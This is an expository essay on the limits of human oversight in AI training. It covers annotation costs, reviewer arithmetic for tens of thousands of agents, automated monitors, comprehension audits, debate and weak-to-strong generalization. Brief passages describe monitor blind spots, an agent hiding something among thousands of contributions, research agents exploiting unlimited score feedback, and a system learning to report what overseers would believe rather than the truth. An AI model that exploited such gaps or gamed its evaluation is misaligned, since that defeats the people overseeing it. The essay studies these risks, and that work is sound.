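| A1 | 15 | 24 | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| A2 | 7 | 30 | 4.5 | 10.1 |
| AX | 9 | 17 | 1.9 | 6.5 |
| AY | 25 | 61 | 2.4 | 11.4 |

People already find reasons when they reach a verdict, so highlighting those reasons adds less work than you might expect from the number of highlights. Annotator A1 took 24 seconds per kilobyte to give a verdict and highlight the reasons, and just as long to highlight them when the researchers supplied the verdict. The overhead of highlighting was largest for A2, who was fastest at giving verdicts alone. Zaidan and colleagues expected the overhead to be smaller in many other tasks, because a film review contains many reasons for a single yes-or-no label.

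In one later experiment, supporting a judgement with an excerpt took experienced workers almost no extra time. McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016), in *Why Is That Relevant?*, paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to judge whether web pages were relevant to a search. Some workers also had to paste in two or three sentences from the page that supported their judgement. Experienced workers, defined as those who had completed at least 20 tasks, took 29 seconds on average with the excerpt and 27 without. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020), in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, report the same pattern. Only 8% of the workers had completed that many tasks, but they supplied about half of the judgements. Providing excerpts slowed workers down while they were still learning the task.

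Asking for excerpts also made the judgements better, even when the researchers ignored the excerpts. A single worker's relevant-or-not judgement was right 65% of the time without an excerpt and 80% with one. Agreement between workers rose from 0.61 to 0.79, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. McDonnell and colleagues suggest that people think harder when they have to justify an answer, and that inventing a plausible excerpt takes as much effort as doing the task honestly. At five cents per judgement, combining five judgements without excerpts gave 86% accuracy for 25 cents, while combining three with excerpts gave nearly 90% for 15 cents.

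The same experiment gives a rough idea of how long it takes people to write short reasons. Reviewers saw another worker's rating and excerpt, confirmed or changed the rating, and explained their decision in their own words. Experienced reviewers took 26 seconds. Accuracy was 85% with one reviewer and 96% with four. Commenting on someone else's judgement is probably easier than writing an explanation from scratch, and longer material takes far more time. Wu and colleagues reported that marking errors in long answers took six minutes per question.

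### Annotations that disagree or miss something

Zaidan and colleagues counted two highlights as a match if they overlapped at all. By that measure, AY marked 80% of A1's highlights, but A1 marked only 40% of AY's. When compared with all the other annotators, 91% of A1's highlights and 76% of AY's matched at least one other person's. The annotators therefore disagreed more about how much to mark than about what counts as evidence. That still matters if a training method treats unmarked text as irrelevant, because a model would then learn different things from the same review depending on who annotated it.

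More careful instructions can reduce disagreement, but they take more work. In the hate speech dataset of Rehman and colleagues, three people annotated each of almost 17,000 posts, producing about 50,000 sets of marks. Agreement was 61% to 80% in the early rounds. The researchers then held more guidance sessions and had the annotators mark the data again, which raised overall agreement to between 0.81 and 0.85 on the same kind of chance-corrected scale. Some of that increase may come from annotators learning a shared convention rather than becoming more accurate.

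*RES* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes three further problems with the masks people draw on images. Its example is a picture that a model should classify as wild nature because of its flowers. The hand-drawn outline cuts off the edges of some flowers, so the boundary is inexact. The annotator missed one flower entirely, so the marked region is incomplete. The mask also contains only yes-or-no values, while the model's attribution map contains a continuous range of scores, so the formats are inconsistent.

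Their explanation loss addresses each fault. It handles inexact boundaries by blurring the mask, so that pixels just outside the outline get intermediate values, and it learns during training how much to blur. It handles incomplete regions by ignoring every pixel the annotator marked neither relevant nor irrelevant. Because the map and mask have different formats, it compares them twice, once after converting the map to yes-or-no values with a threshold and once using the blurred mask. The yes-or-no comparison also allows a fixed amount of disagreement, called α.

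Suppose an image has four pixels. A person has marked the first two as relevant (+1), the third as irrelevant (−1) and the fourth as neither. The model's scores are 0.8, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, these become +1, −1, −1 and +1. Only the second pixel disagrees with the person's marks, by 2, because the fourth doesn't count. If α is 0.5 and the loss adds up absolute differences, the first comparison contributes

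max(0, 2 − 0.5) = 1.5

Gao and colleagues report better accuracy and better explanations on two image datasets. But each remedy also lets the model rely on the wrong features. In the example, the model's highest score is on the fourth pixel, and the loss doesn't penalize it. If that pixel were part of an unnoticed shortcut, such as the grey square in Decoy MNIST, the model could use it freely. Blurring the mask also encourages some reliance on the background next to an object. And since nobody knows how wrong the annotations are, the researchers have to choose α by trial, and it allows for the model's mistakes as much as the annotator's.

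### How many reviewers 30,000 agents would need

Datasets of this kind contain thousands of examples, but AI agents now produce far more material than that every minute. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published figures on its own use of AI in research. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform.

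Assume that each agent takes one action a minute that someone ought to review, and that a review takes 30 seconds. Neither figure comes from Anthropic. The number of people who would have to be reviewing at every moment is then

30,000 agents × 1 action per minute × 0.5 minutes per review = 15,000 people

Agents work all 168 hours of the week. If each employee works 40 hours a week and takes no holidays, keeping 15,000 on duty at all times would take 15,000 × 168 / 40 = 63,000 employees.

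The assumed rate of one action a minute is close to what the company reported. Automated monitors analysed more than 1 billion agent decisions in August. If those decisions came from the same 30,000 agents, each agent made about 0.75 a minute, and reviewing them would take 11,000 people working at once.

The assumption that a review takes thirty seconds is weaker. Experienced workers needed about that long to judge a web page, but a web page makes sense on its own. To judge whether an agent should have changed a line of code, a reviewer may need to know what the agent was trying to do and what it did earlier. At five minutes per review, the first calculation gives 150,000 people. Reviewing several actions together would save time, but people still couldn't review everything under any plausible combination of these numbers.

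### Annotating a chosen subset

The simplest response is to annotate only some examples and choose them well. Ross and colleagues needed only 50 annotated images to switch a network from one rule to another, as long as every batch included some of them. Zaidan and colleagues suggested collecting highlights only for the rarer classes, where each additional example is most informative. Lightman and colleagues chose to label wrong solutions that their reward model had rated highly.

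All of these methods need a rule for choosing which examples to show people, and people never see the rest. A program that chooses the examples a model is least sure about will tend to skip those on which a shortcut makes the model confident. A random sample avoids this bias but usually misses rare failures. If one transcript in 10,000 contains a serious problem, a random sample of 50 has about a 0.5% chance of including one.

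### Marking words once

Choi, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Less is More*, tried marking the vocabulary of a dataset instead of its texts. An annotator decides once whether "crowded" matters for judging restaurants, and a program then marks the word wherever it occurs. In a set of film reviews, this cut the number of words to consider by 97.5%, from 5 million to 124,000. In the other two datasets, the reductions were 92.3% and 90.5%.

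In the experiments, the researchers took the marks from a public dictionary of words that express feelings and, for sorting posts about baseball and hockey, from a program that finds names, so nobody had to add them by hand.

The disadvantage of a word list is that the same word can matter in one text and mislead in another. In "this place is small and crowded but the service is quick", a reader who knows that the review is negative would mark "crowded" but not "quick", whereas a word list marks both. Choi and colleagues therefore use the model to adjust the marks for each text. For each marked word, a program sets the word's attention weight to zero, rescales the others and checks how far the prediction moves. If it moves by less than 0.3, for example if the probability of "negative" falls from 0.8 to 0.7, the program halves the importance of that mark. The model then trains on the adjusted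 marks, and the process repeats.

The table gives accuracy in percent for a small recurrent network. The last column is for the posts about sport.

| Source of the attention targets | Sentences from film reviews | Whole film reviews | Baseball or hockey |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.96 | 88.07 | 86.04 |
| The attention of a network trained on labels only | 83.53 | 86.93 | 85.12 |
| Word lists | 85.12 | 89.30 | 87.19 |
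| Word lists, adjusted for each text | 85.72 | 90.10 | 89.13 |

Word lists helped on all three datasets, and adjusting them helped more. But BERT scored between 91.67% and 94.10% without any annotations, so using a better model helped more than any of the annotations did.

The evidence that less annotation is better is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. Choi and colleagues had someone highlight the reasons in 500 film reviews one by one, and a network trained on those highlights was more accurate than one trained on word lists. They stopped at 500 because marking more was too expensive. Word lists could cover the whole dataset, and that is a strong reason to use them. But the experiment does not show that they are better for any given review.

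The adjustment step can also weaken the annotations that matter most, because it treats what the network already uses as evidence of what it should use. Suppose a network rates restaurants by the word "quick" and gives little weight to "crowded". Setting the attention on "crowded" to zero barely changes its prediction, so the program halves the importance of that mark, even though a person listed the word because the network should use it.

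Even without this step, a list treats "crowded" and "never crowded" alike. And although training on it lowers the attention on unmarked words, such as a director's name, the vectors at marked words can still carry information about that name, as they can in BERT.

### Having a model write the annotations

Researchers have long considered having a program supply the marks for each text. In 2010, *Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification* reported that automatically generated rationales were just as helpful as human ones, a result it described as unexpected.

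The second row of Choi and colleagues' table is a reason not to generalise from that. Accuracy was lower than with no targets on all three datasets when the targets came from a network trained only on labels. A network's own attention contains only what it could have learned from the labels, and training on that attention repeats the network's errors. Adjusting these targets for each text brought accuracy slightly above the unsupervised network on two of the datasets. Generated marks seem more likely to help if they come from a source with information the trained model lacks, such as a dictionary of words that express feelings.

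A large language model has more of that kind of information, but with gaps. Rehman and colleagues give the example of a Hindi post that tells anyone who feels offended to comment, because dogs are allowed to bark. The human annotator marked the word for dogs and the expressions for feeling offended and barking. Three language models recognised "dogs" as abusive but missed the other two expressions, whose force depends on how people use them in Hindi. If those models had marked the training data, a classifier could have learned to miss the same expressions, and comparing its explanations with the training marks would not have revealed the error.

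A person can check a sample of the generated marks, which is faster than writing them. Checking catches wrong marks better than missing ones, because the reviewer has nothing to look at when a mark is missing.

### Reward models and written principles

A learned reward model scores each output in place of a person. Lightman and colleagues collected human labels for steps in 75,000 solutions, and their reward model then scored as many as 930,000 more. After the labels are collected, each additional score takes only computing time. But the labellers never see most of the outputs the model scores, including the unfamiliar ones on which it is least reliable. Developers can ask people to judge the latest outputs, but this brings back some of the work the reward model was supposed to remove.

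Developers can also write down what they want and have a language model apply it. A principle such as "prefer the answer that does not invent a source" takes a minute to write, and the model can use it to judge any number of comparisons. To change their policy, developers can then edit a sentence instead of collecting new labels.

People still don't check how the AI grader applies the principle in each case. They can compare its decisions with their own on a sample, which gives a good estimate of how often it is right overall but can easily miss rare mistakes. Suppose the grader misreads the principle in one comparison out of 1,000. A sample of 400 has only a one-in-three chance of including such a case. A million comparisons would include about 1,000 of them, and if they had something in common, training could teach the main model to exploit it.

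At Anthropic, very little of such work reaches a person. Mint reports that an automated monitor checks every action by an agent before it takes effect. In August, the monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 decisions. A separate system examines what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of these, the highest-priority cases, go to people.

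At 30 seconds each, one person could check all the blocked decisions in about 180 hours, a little more than a month's work. Checking the decisions that the monitor allowed would take more than 8 million hours. People can therefore find out with fairly little work how often the monitor stops something harmless, but not how often it lets something harmful through. Similarly, an automated ranking selects the 50 worst transcripts each week, so people reading them learn little about problems that the ranking missed.

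### Judging a concept once

If a network makes the same kind of mistake in thousands of texts, a person might correct the concept behind the mistake instead of marking each text. The biologist who ruled out the background in the leaf images did something similar, which worked because the background was easy to locate in every picture. Concepts are harder to locate in text because the same concept can appear in many different words.

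Researchers look for such concepts in the vectors that a network computes between its input and its output. One tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild each of these vectors by adding a few directions from a large collection. It learns the directions without human labels. A person or another language model then reads the passages in which a direction is most active to work out what it represents. If these are all copied headings from a hospital form, for example, the direction probably represents the form and not the patient's condition.

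Blocking a concept means removing its direction from the network's calculations. In the simplest version, if a vector is (3, 4) and the unwanted concept is the direction (1, 0), the vector becomes (0, 4). Fine-tuning, a further round of training, can then teach the network to do its task without that concept.

*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) tested this approach on ClinicalBERT, a version of BERT for medical text. The researchers blocked concepts related either to mortality, which should matter for the task, or to artefacts in the data. Blocking the artefact concepts improved both measures of accuracy, while blocking the same number of mortality concepts made both worse.

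Matching the number of blocked concepts helps to rule out the explanation that Shrestha and colleagues found for HINT, where almost any disturbance to training helped. If blocking concepts worked only as regularisation, the choice of concepts should not have mattered. But blocking the concepts that a task depends on is a harsh control. Blocking randomly chosen concepts would have shown more clearly how much of the improvement came from removing artefacts.

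With this method, labelling time depends on the number of concepts, not the number of examples. Judging 10,000 directions at one minute each would take 167 hours. But a mistake affects every note. Blocking a direction removes useful evidence if someone has mislabelled it, or if the concept is an artefact in one hospital and a real symptom in another. People can judge only the concepts that the autoencoder has separated. A shortcut may be spread over many directions that each look harmless, or the network may learn a new way to represent it during fine-tuning.

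### Auditing whether people understand the work

The remedies above reduce the number of judgements people have to make about an AI system's inputs or outputs. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose checking people's comprehension instead. They argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts can't understand. They say they know of no published work on how human review could keep pace with the code and experiments that automated research produces.

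Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI already writes at least 75% of their new code. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. To see what happens to review under this pressure, Bodkin and colleagues examined open-source AI projects on GitHub, where programmers share code and comment on each other's proposed changes. They compared early 2024, before AI agents were common, with late 2025 to mid-2026, covering 224 organisations and between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted changes per quarter.

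The median amount of code submitted by regular contributors rose by 183%. Among changes with no detected use of AI, the share that another person formally reviewed stayed at about 80%. This share was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with traces of AI use, but the gap disappeared when contributors were weighted equally. Among accounts that automatically submit very large numbers of changes, the reviewed share fell below 30%.

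The clearest decline was in comments. By June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for changes that used AI and to 46% for other changes. Together with the growth in code, this suggests that reviewers were writing about as many comments as before on almost three times as much code. The comparison is rough because the figures for code and comments do not cover exactly the same changes. Fewer comments also do not prove that reviewers understood less, since they may have discussed the code elsewhere or found less to object to. Bodkin and colleagues call the decline suggestive and note that open-source projects differ from the private work of leading AI companies.

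A comprehension audit would directly test whether people at a company understand the work they are responsible for. Independent auditors with access to the company's internal work would choose a contribution, such as a new training method or a completed experiment, which may consist of hundreds of separate changes. After studying it, they would call in the people responsible at short notice for a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, similar to the oral defence of a thesis. The contributors would explain how the design works, why they chose it, how it fails and what the results mean. They could use AI to find and display material but not to answer. Each important part would have to be understood by at least one contributor, but nobody would have to explain a neural network's behaviour beyond what the field already knows.

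The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company has to pause releasing anything that depends on the contribution until the people responsible show that they understand it. Repeated failures can lead to the suspension of a whole unit's permission to release its work. Individuals are not supposed to be penalized for a failed audit, since fear of punishment would encourage them to hide gaps in their knowledge.

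Because the aim is to detect a general loss of understanding, auditors need only a sample. If a fraction f of all contributions would fail, the chance that n random audits include at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many audits this requires:

| Contributions that would fail | For a 50% chance of detection | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
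| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

If 25% of a company's contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits a quarter would almost certainly reveal the problem, even among many thousands of contributions. If only 1% would fail, it would take 459 audits. The calculation assumes that auditors recognise every failure they see. If they missed 40% of failures, they would need 29 audits instead of 17. For rarer problems, Bodkin and colleagues propose that auditors look for warning signs, such as people spending less time inspecting what their agents produce.

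The proposal has not been tried at an AI company. It describes the grading standards as immature and proposes beginning with a trial in which a failed audit would not force a company to stop anything. It also acknowledges that auditors may depend on the companies they audit for money or access, and that contributors may study the code just before the meeting, although the short notice is meant to make this difficult.

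The audits could still reveal that the people who approve the work no longer understand it, which no amount of machine grading would reveal. But they would not show that the work is correct. A team can understand a training method well and still overlook a faulty line in it, and if an agent hid something in one contribution out of thousands, the audits would probably never include that contribution.

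## When people cannot judge the example

Comprehension audits assume that people with enough time to study a piece of work can understand it. Time does not help if they cannot see the evidence, and it may not help much if they lack the knowledge to tell a right answer from a wrong one. Their mistakes then enter the training data, where a model can learn them.

### Evidence people cannot see

In 2018, Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a network on photographs from about 284,000 patients of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The network learned to predict several facts about the patients, including their sex, which eye doctors did not know how to tell from such a photograph. Given one photograph of a man's retina and one of a woman's, the network scored the man's higher for "male" about 97% of the time.

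Labels for predicting sex from retinal images are easy to get, because medical records include the patient's sex. But nobody could have supplied useful explanation annotations. A doctor asked to outline the evidence would have had to guess, and an explanation loss would then have penalised the network for using the evidence it had found. The network's heat maps for sex mostly highlighted the optic disc, the blood vessels and the centre of the retina, but they didn't show what in those areas indicated the patient's sex.

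People also cannot tell from heat maps like these whether the network has found a real difference or a shortcut. The biologist in the sugar beet experiment could rule out the background because she knew it had nothing to do with the disease. Nobody had similar knowledge about sex and the retina. If one clinic had treated mostly men and used an unusual camera, a network could have learned to recognise the camera. Researchers can test for this with photographs from clinics and cameras that were not in the training data, but the test only measures whether the network's answers are correct and does not show what they are based on.

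Accurate networks may also differ from people on ordinary photographs. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel et al., 2022) compared 84 image networks with data on which parts of a picture people use to recognise an object. The more accurate networks tended to agree less with people. However, adding an explanation loss based on the human data made networks both more accurate and more similar to people, so the trade-off is not inevitable, at least for everyday objects that people recognise easily. The underlying trend seems to have continued. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) found that agreement with primate vision had levelled off, and on some measures fallen, as networks reached or passed human accuracy.

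If a very accurate network disagrees with human annotations, it may be using a shortcut or real evidence that people overlook. Collecting more annotations cannot show which, because they would also record only what people can see.

### Answers people cannot verify

RLHF doesn't require anyone to mark evidence, but it relies on checking an output being easier than producing it, just as choosing a smartphone is easier than building one. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024) describes this idea as the common theme of scalable oversight, in which AI assistants could make checking even easier.

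How much easier it is to check an answer than to produce one depends on the task. Anyone can check a completed sudoku in a minute, but finding a subtle bug in a program may require understanding the program as well as its author does. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites a result by Sinha and co-authors in which language models often failed to show that a subtly incorrect program was wrong, even when they could write a correct one.

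In an early test in 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than people alone or the model alone. But when Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. They suggest that some participants answered the questions they knew and copied the model's answers to the rest.

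This strategy can beat the model without any checking. Suppose a person knows 20% of the answers and the model is right on 75% of the remaining questions. The person's score is then

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.80

If the model is also right on 75% of the questions the person knows, it scores only 0.75. The person's advantage disappears once a newer model can correctly answer every question the person can.

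### Two studies of people checking a model

Recchia and colleagues therefore chose questions that their participants would know little about, covering contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. Each question had two possible answers, and participants knew that the model was usually but not always right.

In the first study, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each. For each question, they gave a first answer and said how confident they were, then questioned a model freely and gave a final answer. Before the conversation, half of them also read a model-written argument for each of the two possible answers. They talked to GPT-3.5, although the paper names GPT-4 in another description of the same study. The model's answer was right on three of each person's four questions.

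The second study gave people more time and outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions each. For each one, they read a detailed answer by GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer, such as what a particular Lojban word means. A separate group of ten did the research without AI help.

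| Study | Help | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First | None (first answer) | 55 |
| First | Conversation with the model | 69 |
| First | Arguments for both answers, then conversation | 73 |
| Second | Online research only (ten people) | 73 |
| Second | The model's answer and online research | 74 |
| Second | The same, with research questions written by the model | 73 |

Someone who copied the model's answers would have scored 75% in either study, and no group did better. Across the first study, people's final answers were right 71% of the time, significantly less often than the model's. The research questions made no significant difference overall. Among the 67 freelancers who took part first, those who received the questions did slightly worse, scoring 72% against 74% for those who didn't. Experts thought only about 40% of the research questions were likely to help a non-expert, so better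 questions might have had more effect.

Overall accuracy can hide whether people notice when the model is wrong, which is what matters most for oversight. Someone who copies every answer the model gives scores 75% but catches no mistakes. In the first study, 192 conversations were about questions that the model had originally got wrong, and people gave the right answer in 72 of them. In 20 of those 72, the model had switched to the right answer and argued for it.

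Reading both arguments raised accuracy when the model was wrong and made people less inclined to follow the model in general. The average shift would take someone from 50% confidence in the model's answer to 74% with the arguments and 83% without them. The accuracy result comes from an exploratory analysis, and nothing similar happened with the research questions in the second study.

In the second study, people became more confident in the model's answer after their research even when the answer was wrong. This also happened among the later participants, who earned a $15 bonus for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. People may have trusted the whole answer more whenever they found support for any claim in it. However, the study did not measure how people weighed each piece of evidence,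 and the pages a non-expert finds may also sometimes favour the wrong answer.

Two of the ten people who worked without AI scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the model's answers. But two others scored 50% and 58%, so this small group doesn't show that people would do better without the model. The studies also used older models, two-choice questions and simple forms of help.

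### Why more reviewers may not be enough

Confirmation bias is one example of a wider problem. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, a 2026 paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), name five bottlenecks in human supervision:

- People's judgements are biased and change with the context.
- People hold different values and argue about them.
- People can concentrate on only so much, so they can review only so much.
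- People have trouble working out what would have happened if something had been different.
- People cannot check work that requires expertise they lack.

Hiring more people helps most when there is too much to label. It also averages out careless mistakes, but not mistakes that most people share. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, give examples of shared mistakes from psychology. Adding an irrelevant third option can change which of two options people prefer, and people often stop searching once they find an option that seems good enough. If 100 annotators all prefer a confident answer to a correct one, their majority vote is no better than one annotator's choice.

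Some tasks combine several of these problems. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, calls tasks "fuzzy" when they have no clear evaluation criteria and human judgement of them is systematically flawed. It argues that AI safety research contains many such tasks. For example, a researcher may have to decide whether a set of test results means that a new model is safe to release. Human approval does not show that work on such tasks is correct, so training a model to win approval is not enough.

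### Critiques, debate and trained assistants

One way to help a judge is to train a model to point out flaws in another model's work. A bug may be hard to find but easy to confirm once pointed out. Leike describes an experiment at OpenAI in which people inserted bugs into code written by ChatGPT and recorded what they had done. The researchers then used RLHF to train a critic to find such bugs. The critic missed fewer of them than ChatGPT did, although the test bugs were the same kind as those in training.

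The researchers also tested whether the critic helped people decide which programs were correct. The participants could not run the code, but the researchers knew from tests which programs worked. Participants did better on average with the critic, but the difference was not statistically significant, and Leike describes the result as inconclusive.

In debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. This is meant to make false claims harder to defend, because an equally capable opponent can attack them. Earlier studies reviewed by Recchia and colleagues found that judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser. But the experimenters had told the adviser to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so trusting it was no better than guessing. One of these studies also found that stronger advisers made judges less accurate,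 because the judges agreed with them more often.

A harder test for debate is to compare it with an adviser that argues for its own answer. Kenton and co-authors did this in 2024 with weaker language models as judges, and found that debate had no consistent advantage overall but helped when the stronger model was wrong. The first study by Recchia and colleagues found the same pattern among people who read both arguments. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues said they knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which any oversight method had beaten such an adviser.

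Bowkis and colleagues also argue that existing methods such as debate have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that depend on each other. Suppose three checks of a model each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If the checks fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1³, or 0.1%. If all three rely on the same mistaken assumption, that chance may still be close to 10%. A judge who sees three reassuring reports may not be able to tell which case applies, and AI systems that produce many similar reports could make this worse.

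Developers can also train a model to write answers that are easier to check. In an experiment that Leike calls checkability training, one model tried to solve primary-school mathematics problems correctly, while another tried to write convincing wrong solutions. A small verifier learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, and both other models were rewarded for convincing it. As training went on, people who had 45 seconds per solution became faster and more accurate at judging the first model's work. With ordinary training for correct answers, they became less accurate. But the more checkable model solved fewer problems than it could have, and these problems were already easy enough for people to judge.

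Other researchers want to train assistants for particular oversight tasks in which a finding is easy to confirm. For instance, an assistant could search for messages that lead a chatbot to encourage self-harm. The search may take millions of attempts, but almost anyone can see that a reply it finds is dangerous. Such assistants suit problems that are rare but obvious. They are less helpful when only an expert could recognise the problem, or when the search finds nothing, since the assistant may have looked in the wrong place. The research questions in the second study, a simple and untrained form of such help, did not make people better at judging the model's answers.

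### When a model learns its supervisor's mistakes

If people approve wrong answers, training can teach a model to produce more of them. Random mistakes in their judgments may partly cancel out over many examples. UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* addresses systematic mistakes, which come from sources such as limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots.

A model does not have to copy every mistake in its training data. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a small language model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a larger model on those imperfect labels and compared it with a copy trained on correct ones.

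Their measure, the performance gap recovered (PGR), is

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

The ceiling is the larger model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the supervisor's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5. A student that copied all the supervisor's answers would have a PGR of 0, and one that reached the ceiling would have a PGR of 1.

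A student can do better than its supervisor because it has already learned a lot from ordinary text. The labels may mainly specify the task. Burns and colleagues found that GPT-4 performed almost as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks when its supervisor was only about as capable as GPT-2. This required an extra loss term that favored GPT-4's own confident predictions over the labels.

Results were much worse for reward models, which matter most for RLHF. Leike, who took part in the research, says students trained as reward models barely improved on their supervisors. He considers this some evidence for his view that RLHF will stop working as models improve, but cautions that human supervisors differ from small models.

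A student can also learn its supervisor's mistakes if training goes on too long. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites an earlier finding that developers need to stop training early to prevent this. But knowing when to stop is hard without correct labels.

### Which mistakes a student inherits

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyse weak supervision mathematically. They consider students whose predictions depend linearly on the training labels, which is simpler than fine-tuning a large language model. In the basic case, they split the supervisor's error into a part that the student can represent and a part that it cannot. The student inherits the first part and filters out the second. If all errors are mean squared errors, then

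supervisor's error = inherited part + filtered part

student's error = error after training on correct labels + inherited part

Suppose the supervisor's error is 5, made up of parts of size 4 and 1. The student's error would be 2 if it were trained on correct labels. If the student filters out the larger part, its error is 2 + 1 = 3, which is lower than the supervisor's. If it inherits only the larger part, its error is 2 + 4 = 6, which is higher. Li and Cai describe a similar example, in which supervisors with an average error of 5 produce a student with an error of 3 in one case and 6 in another.

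The most accurate supervisor is therefore not always the best one to learn from. Li and Cai also prove that unlabelled data cannot show whether a student does better than its supervisor. They construct two situations in which the supervisors and students give identical outputs, but a student improves on its supervisor in one and does worse in the other. Telling the two situations apart requires correct labels, although a small number may be enough.

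If something similar holds for language models, human mistakes that follow a pattern are the most worrying. A capable model can easily represent a rule such as "people prefer confident answers", so it may inherit that error in full. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) acknowledges this risk for its own method and adds that a student might also learn from a misaligned supervisor, but it tests neither possibility.

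*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a student model that surpassed its supervisor on one test but not on another. The researchers trained the student to match the output probabilities of a smaller model that was an expert in mathematics. The student's score on difficult science questions rose from 38.9 to 54.4, above the expert's 51.8. Its score on following instructions fell from 26.3 to 25.9, close to the expert's 26.0. The drop is too small to show much alone, but the researchers consider it consistent with the student taking on the expert's limitations. A modified method raised the science score to 56.5 and the instruction score to 27.0.

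### A near-perfect score and its limits

The highest PGR in recent work came from AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a supervisor with about 0.5 billion adjustable weights and a student with about 4 billion to predict which of two chat answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days proposing and testing ideas, and reached 0.97.

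One of the agents' simpler methods, with a PGR of 0.75, trains the student on only half of the examples, chosen for how well their labels fit the way the student already organises the data. For instance, a label gets a better score if examples that the student represents similarly have the same label. This should remove many isolated mistakes. But if the supervisor makes the same mistake on a group of similar examples, their labels will agree, and the method may keep them.

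The results were weaker outside the original setting. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming, but another successful method failed on programming. A method that had reached a PGR of 0.78 raised accuracy by only half a point, within the range of noise, when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. They suspect they did not draw out the model's knowledge well enough.

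The agents also needed feedback based on correct labels. They could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the PGR each time, and they found ways to exploit this. In mathematics, for example, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct, so they could score well without using the supervisor. If people cannot judge the examples, nobody can calculate a PGR to guide the agents. A method developed on tasks with known answers would have to carry over to tasks without them.

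One of the four existing methods in the experiment trained the student to write critiques to help the weak supervisor. None of the four scored above 0.23 on the chat task, so critiques did not close much of the gap for this supervisor, a very small language model. A person might make better use of them.

### Explanations that match what people would believe

Asking the model what it knows might not solve these problems. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report by the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains how this could fail. In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A thief takes the diamond and fools the camera so that the footage still shows it in place. The system has learned enough about the vault to predict what really happened, but a person watching the footage would think the diamond was safe.

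Suppose the developers train the system to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using answers that people have labelled as right or wrong. The system could learn to report what its internal calculations represent, which ARC calls direct translation. Or it could learn to predict what a person who saw the footage would believe, which ARC calls human simulation.

The two strategies give the same answers whenever people judge the situation correctly. When the footage fools people, the label matches the human simulator's answer. Suppose that people label 10,000 cases and are wrong in 100 of them, and that each strategy gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.99. Their cross-entropy losses are

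human simulation: 10,000 × (−ln 0.99) = 101

direct translation: 9,900 × (−ln 0.99) + 100 × (−ln 0.01) = 560

Training therefore favours human simulation. With ten times as many labels and the same error rate, the difference becomes ten times as large. If the developers use only cases in which people are certain to be right, the losses are equal, and more labels still do not favour direct translation. The result then depends on which strategy is easier to learn, as with the pen strokes and the grey square. ARC worried that human simulation might be easier, because translating the internal representations of a very capable system could be much more complicated than predicting a person's beliefs.

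Asking people to label explanations as well as answers does not solve this. In the vault, a person would accept the explanation that the diamond is safe because the camera shows it. A system could learn to give that explanation for the same reason it learned to give the answer. This resembles the earlier experiments in which attribution maps became more plausible while the model's reliance on the evidence barely changed. Better tools would make people harder to fool, but the system could then learn to predict what a person with those tools would believe.

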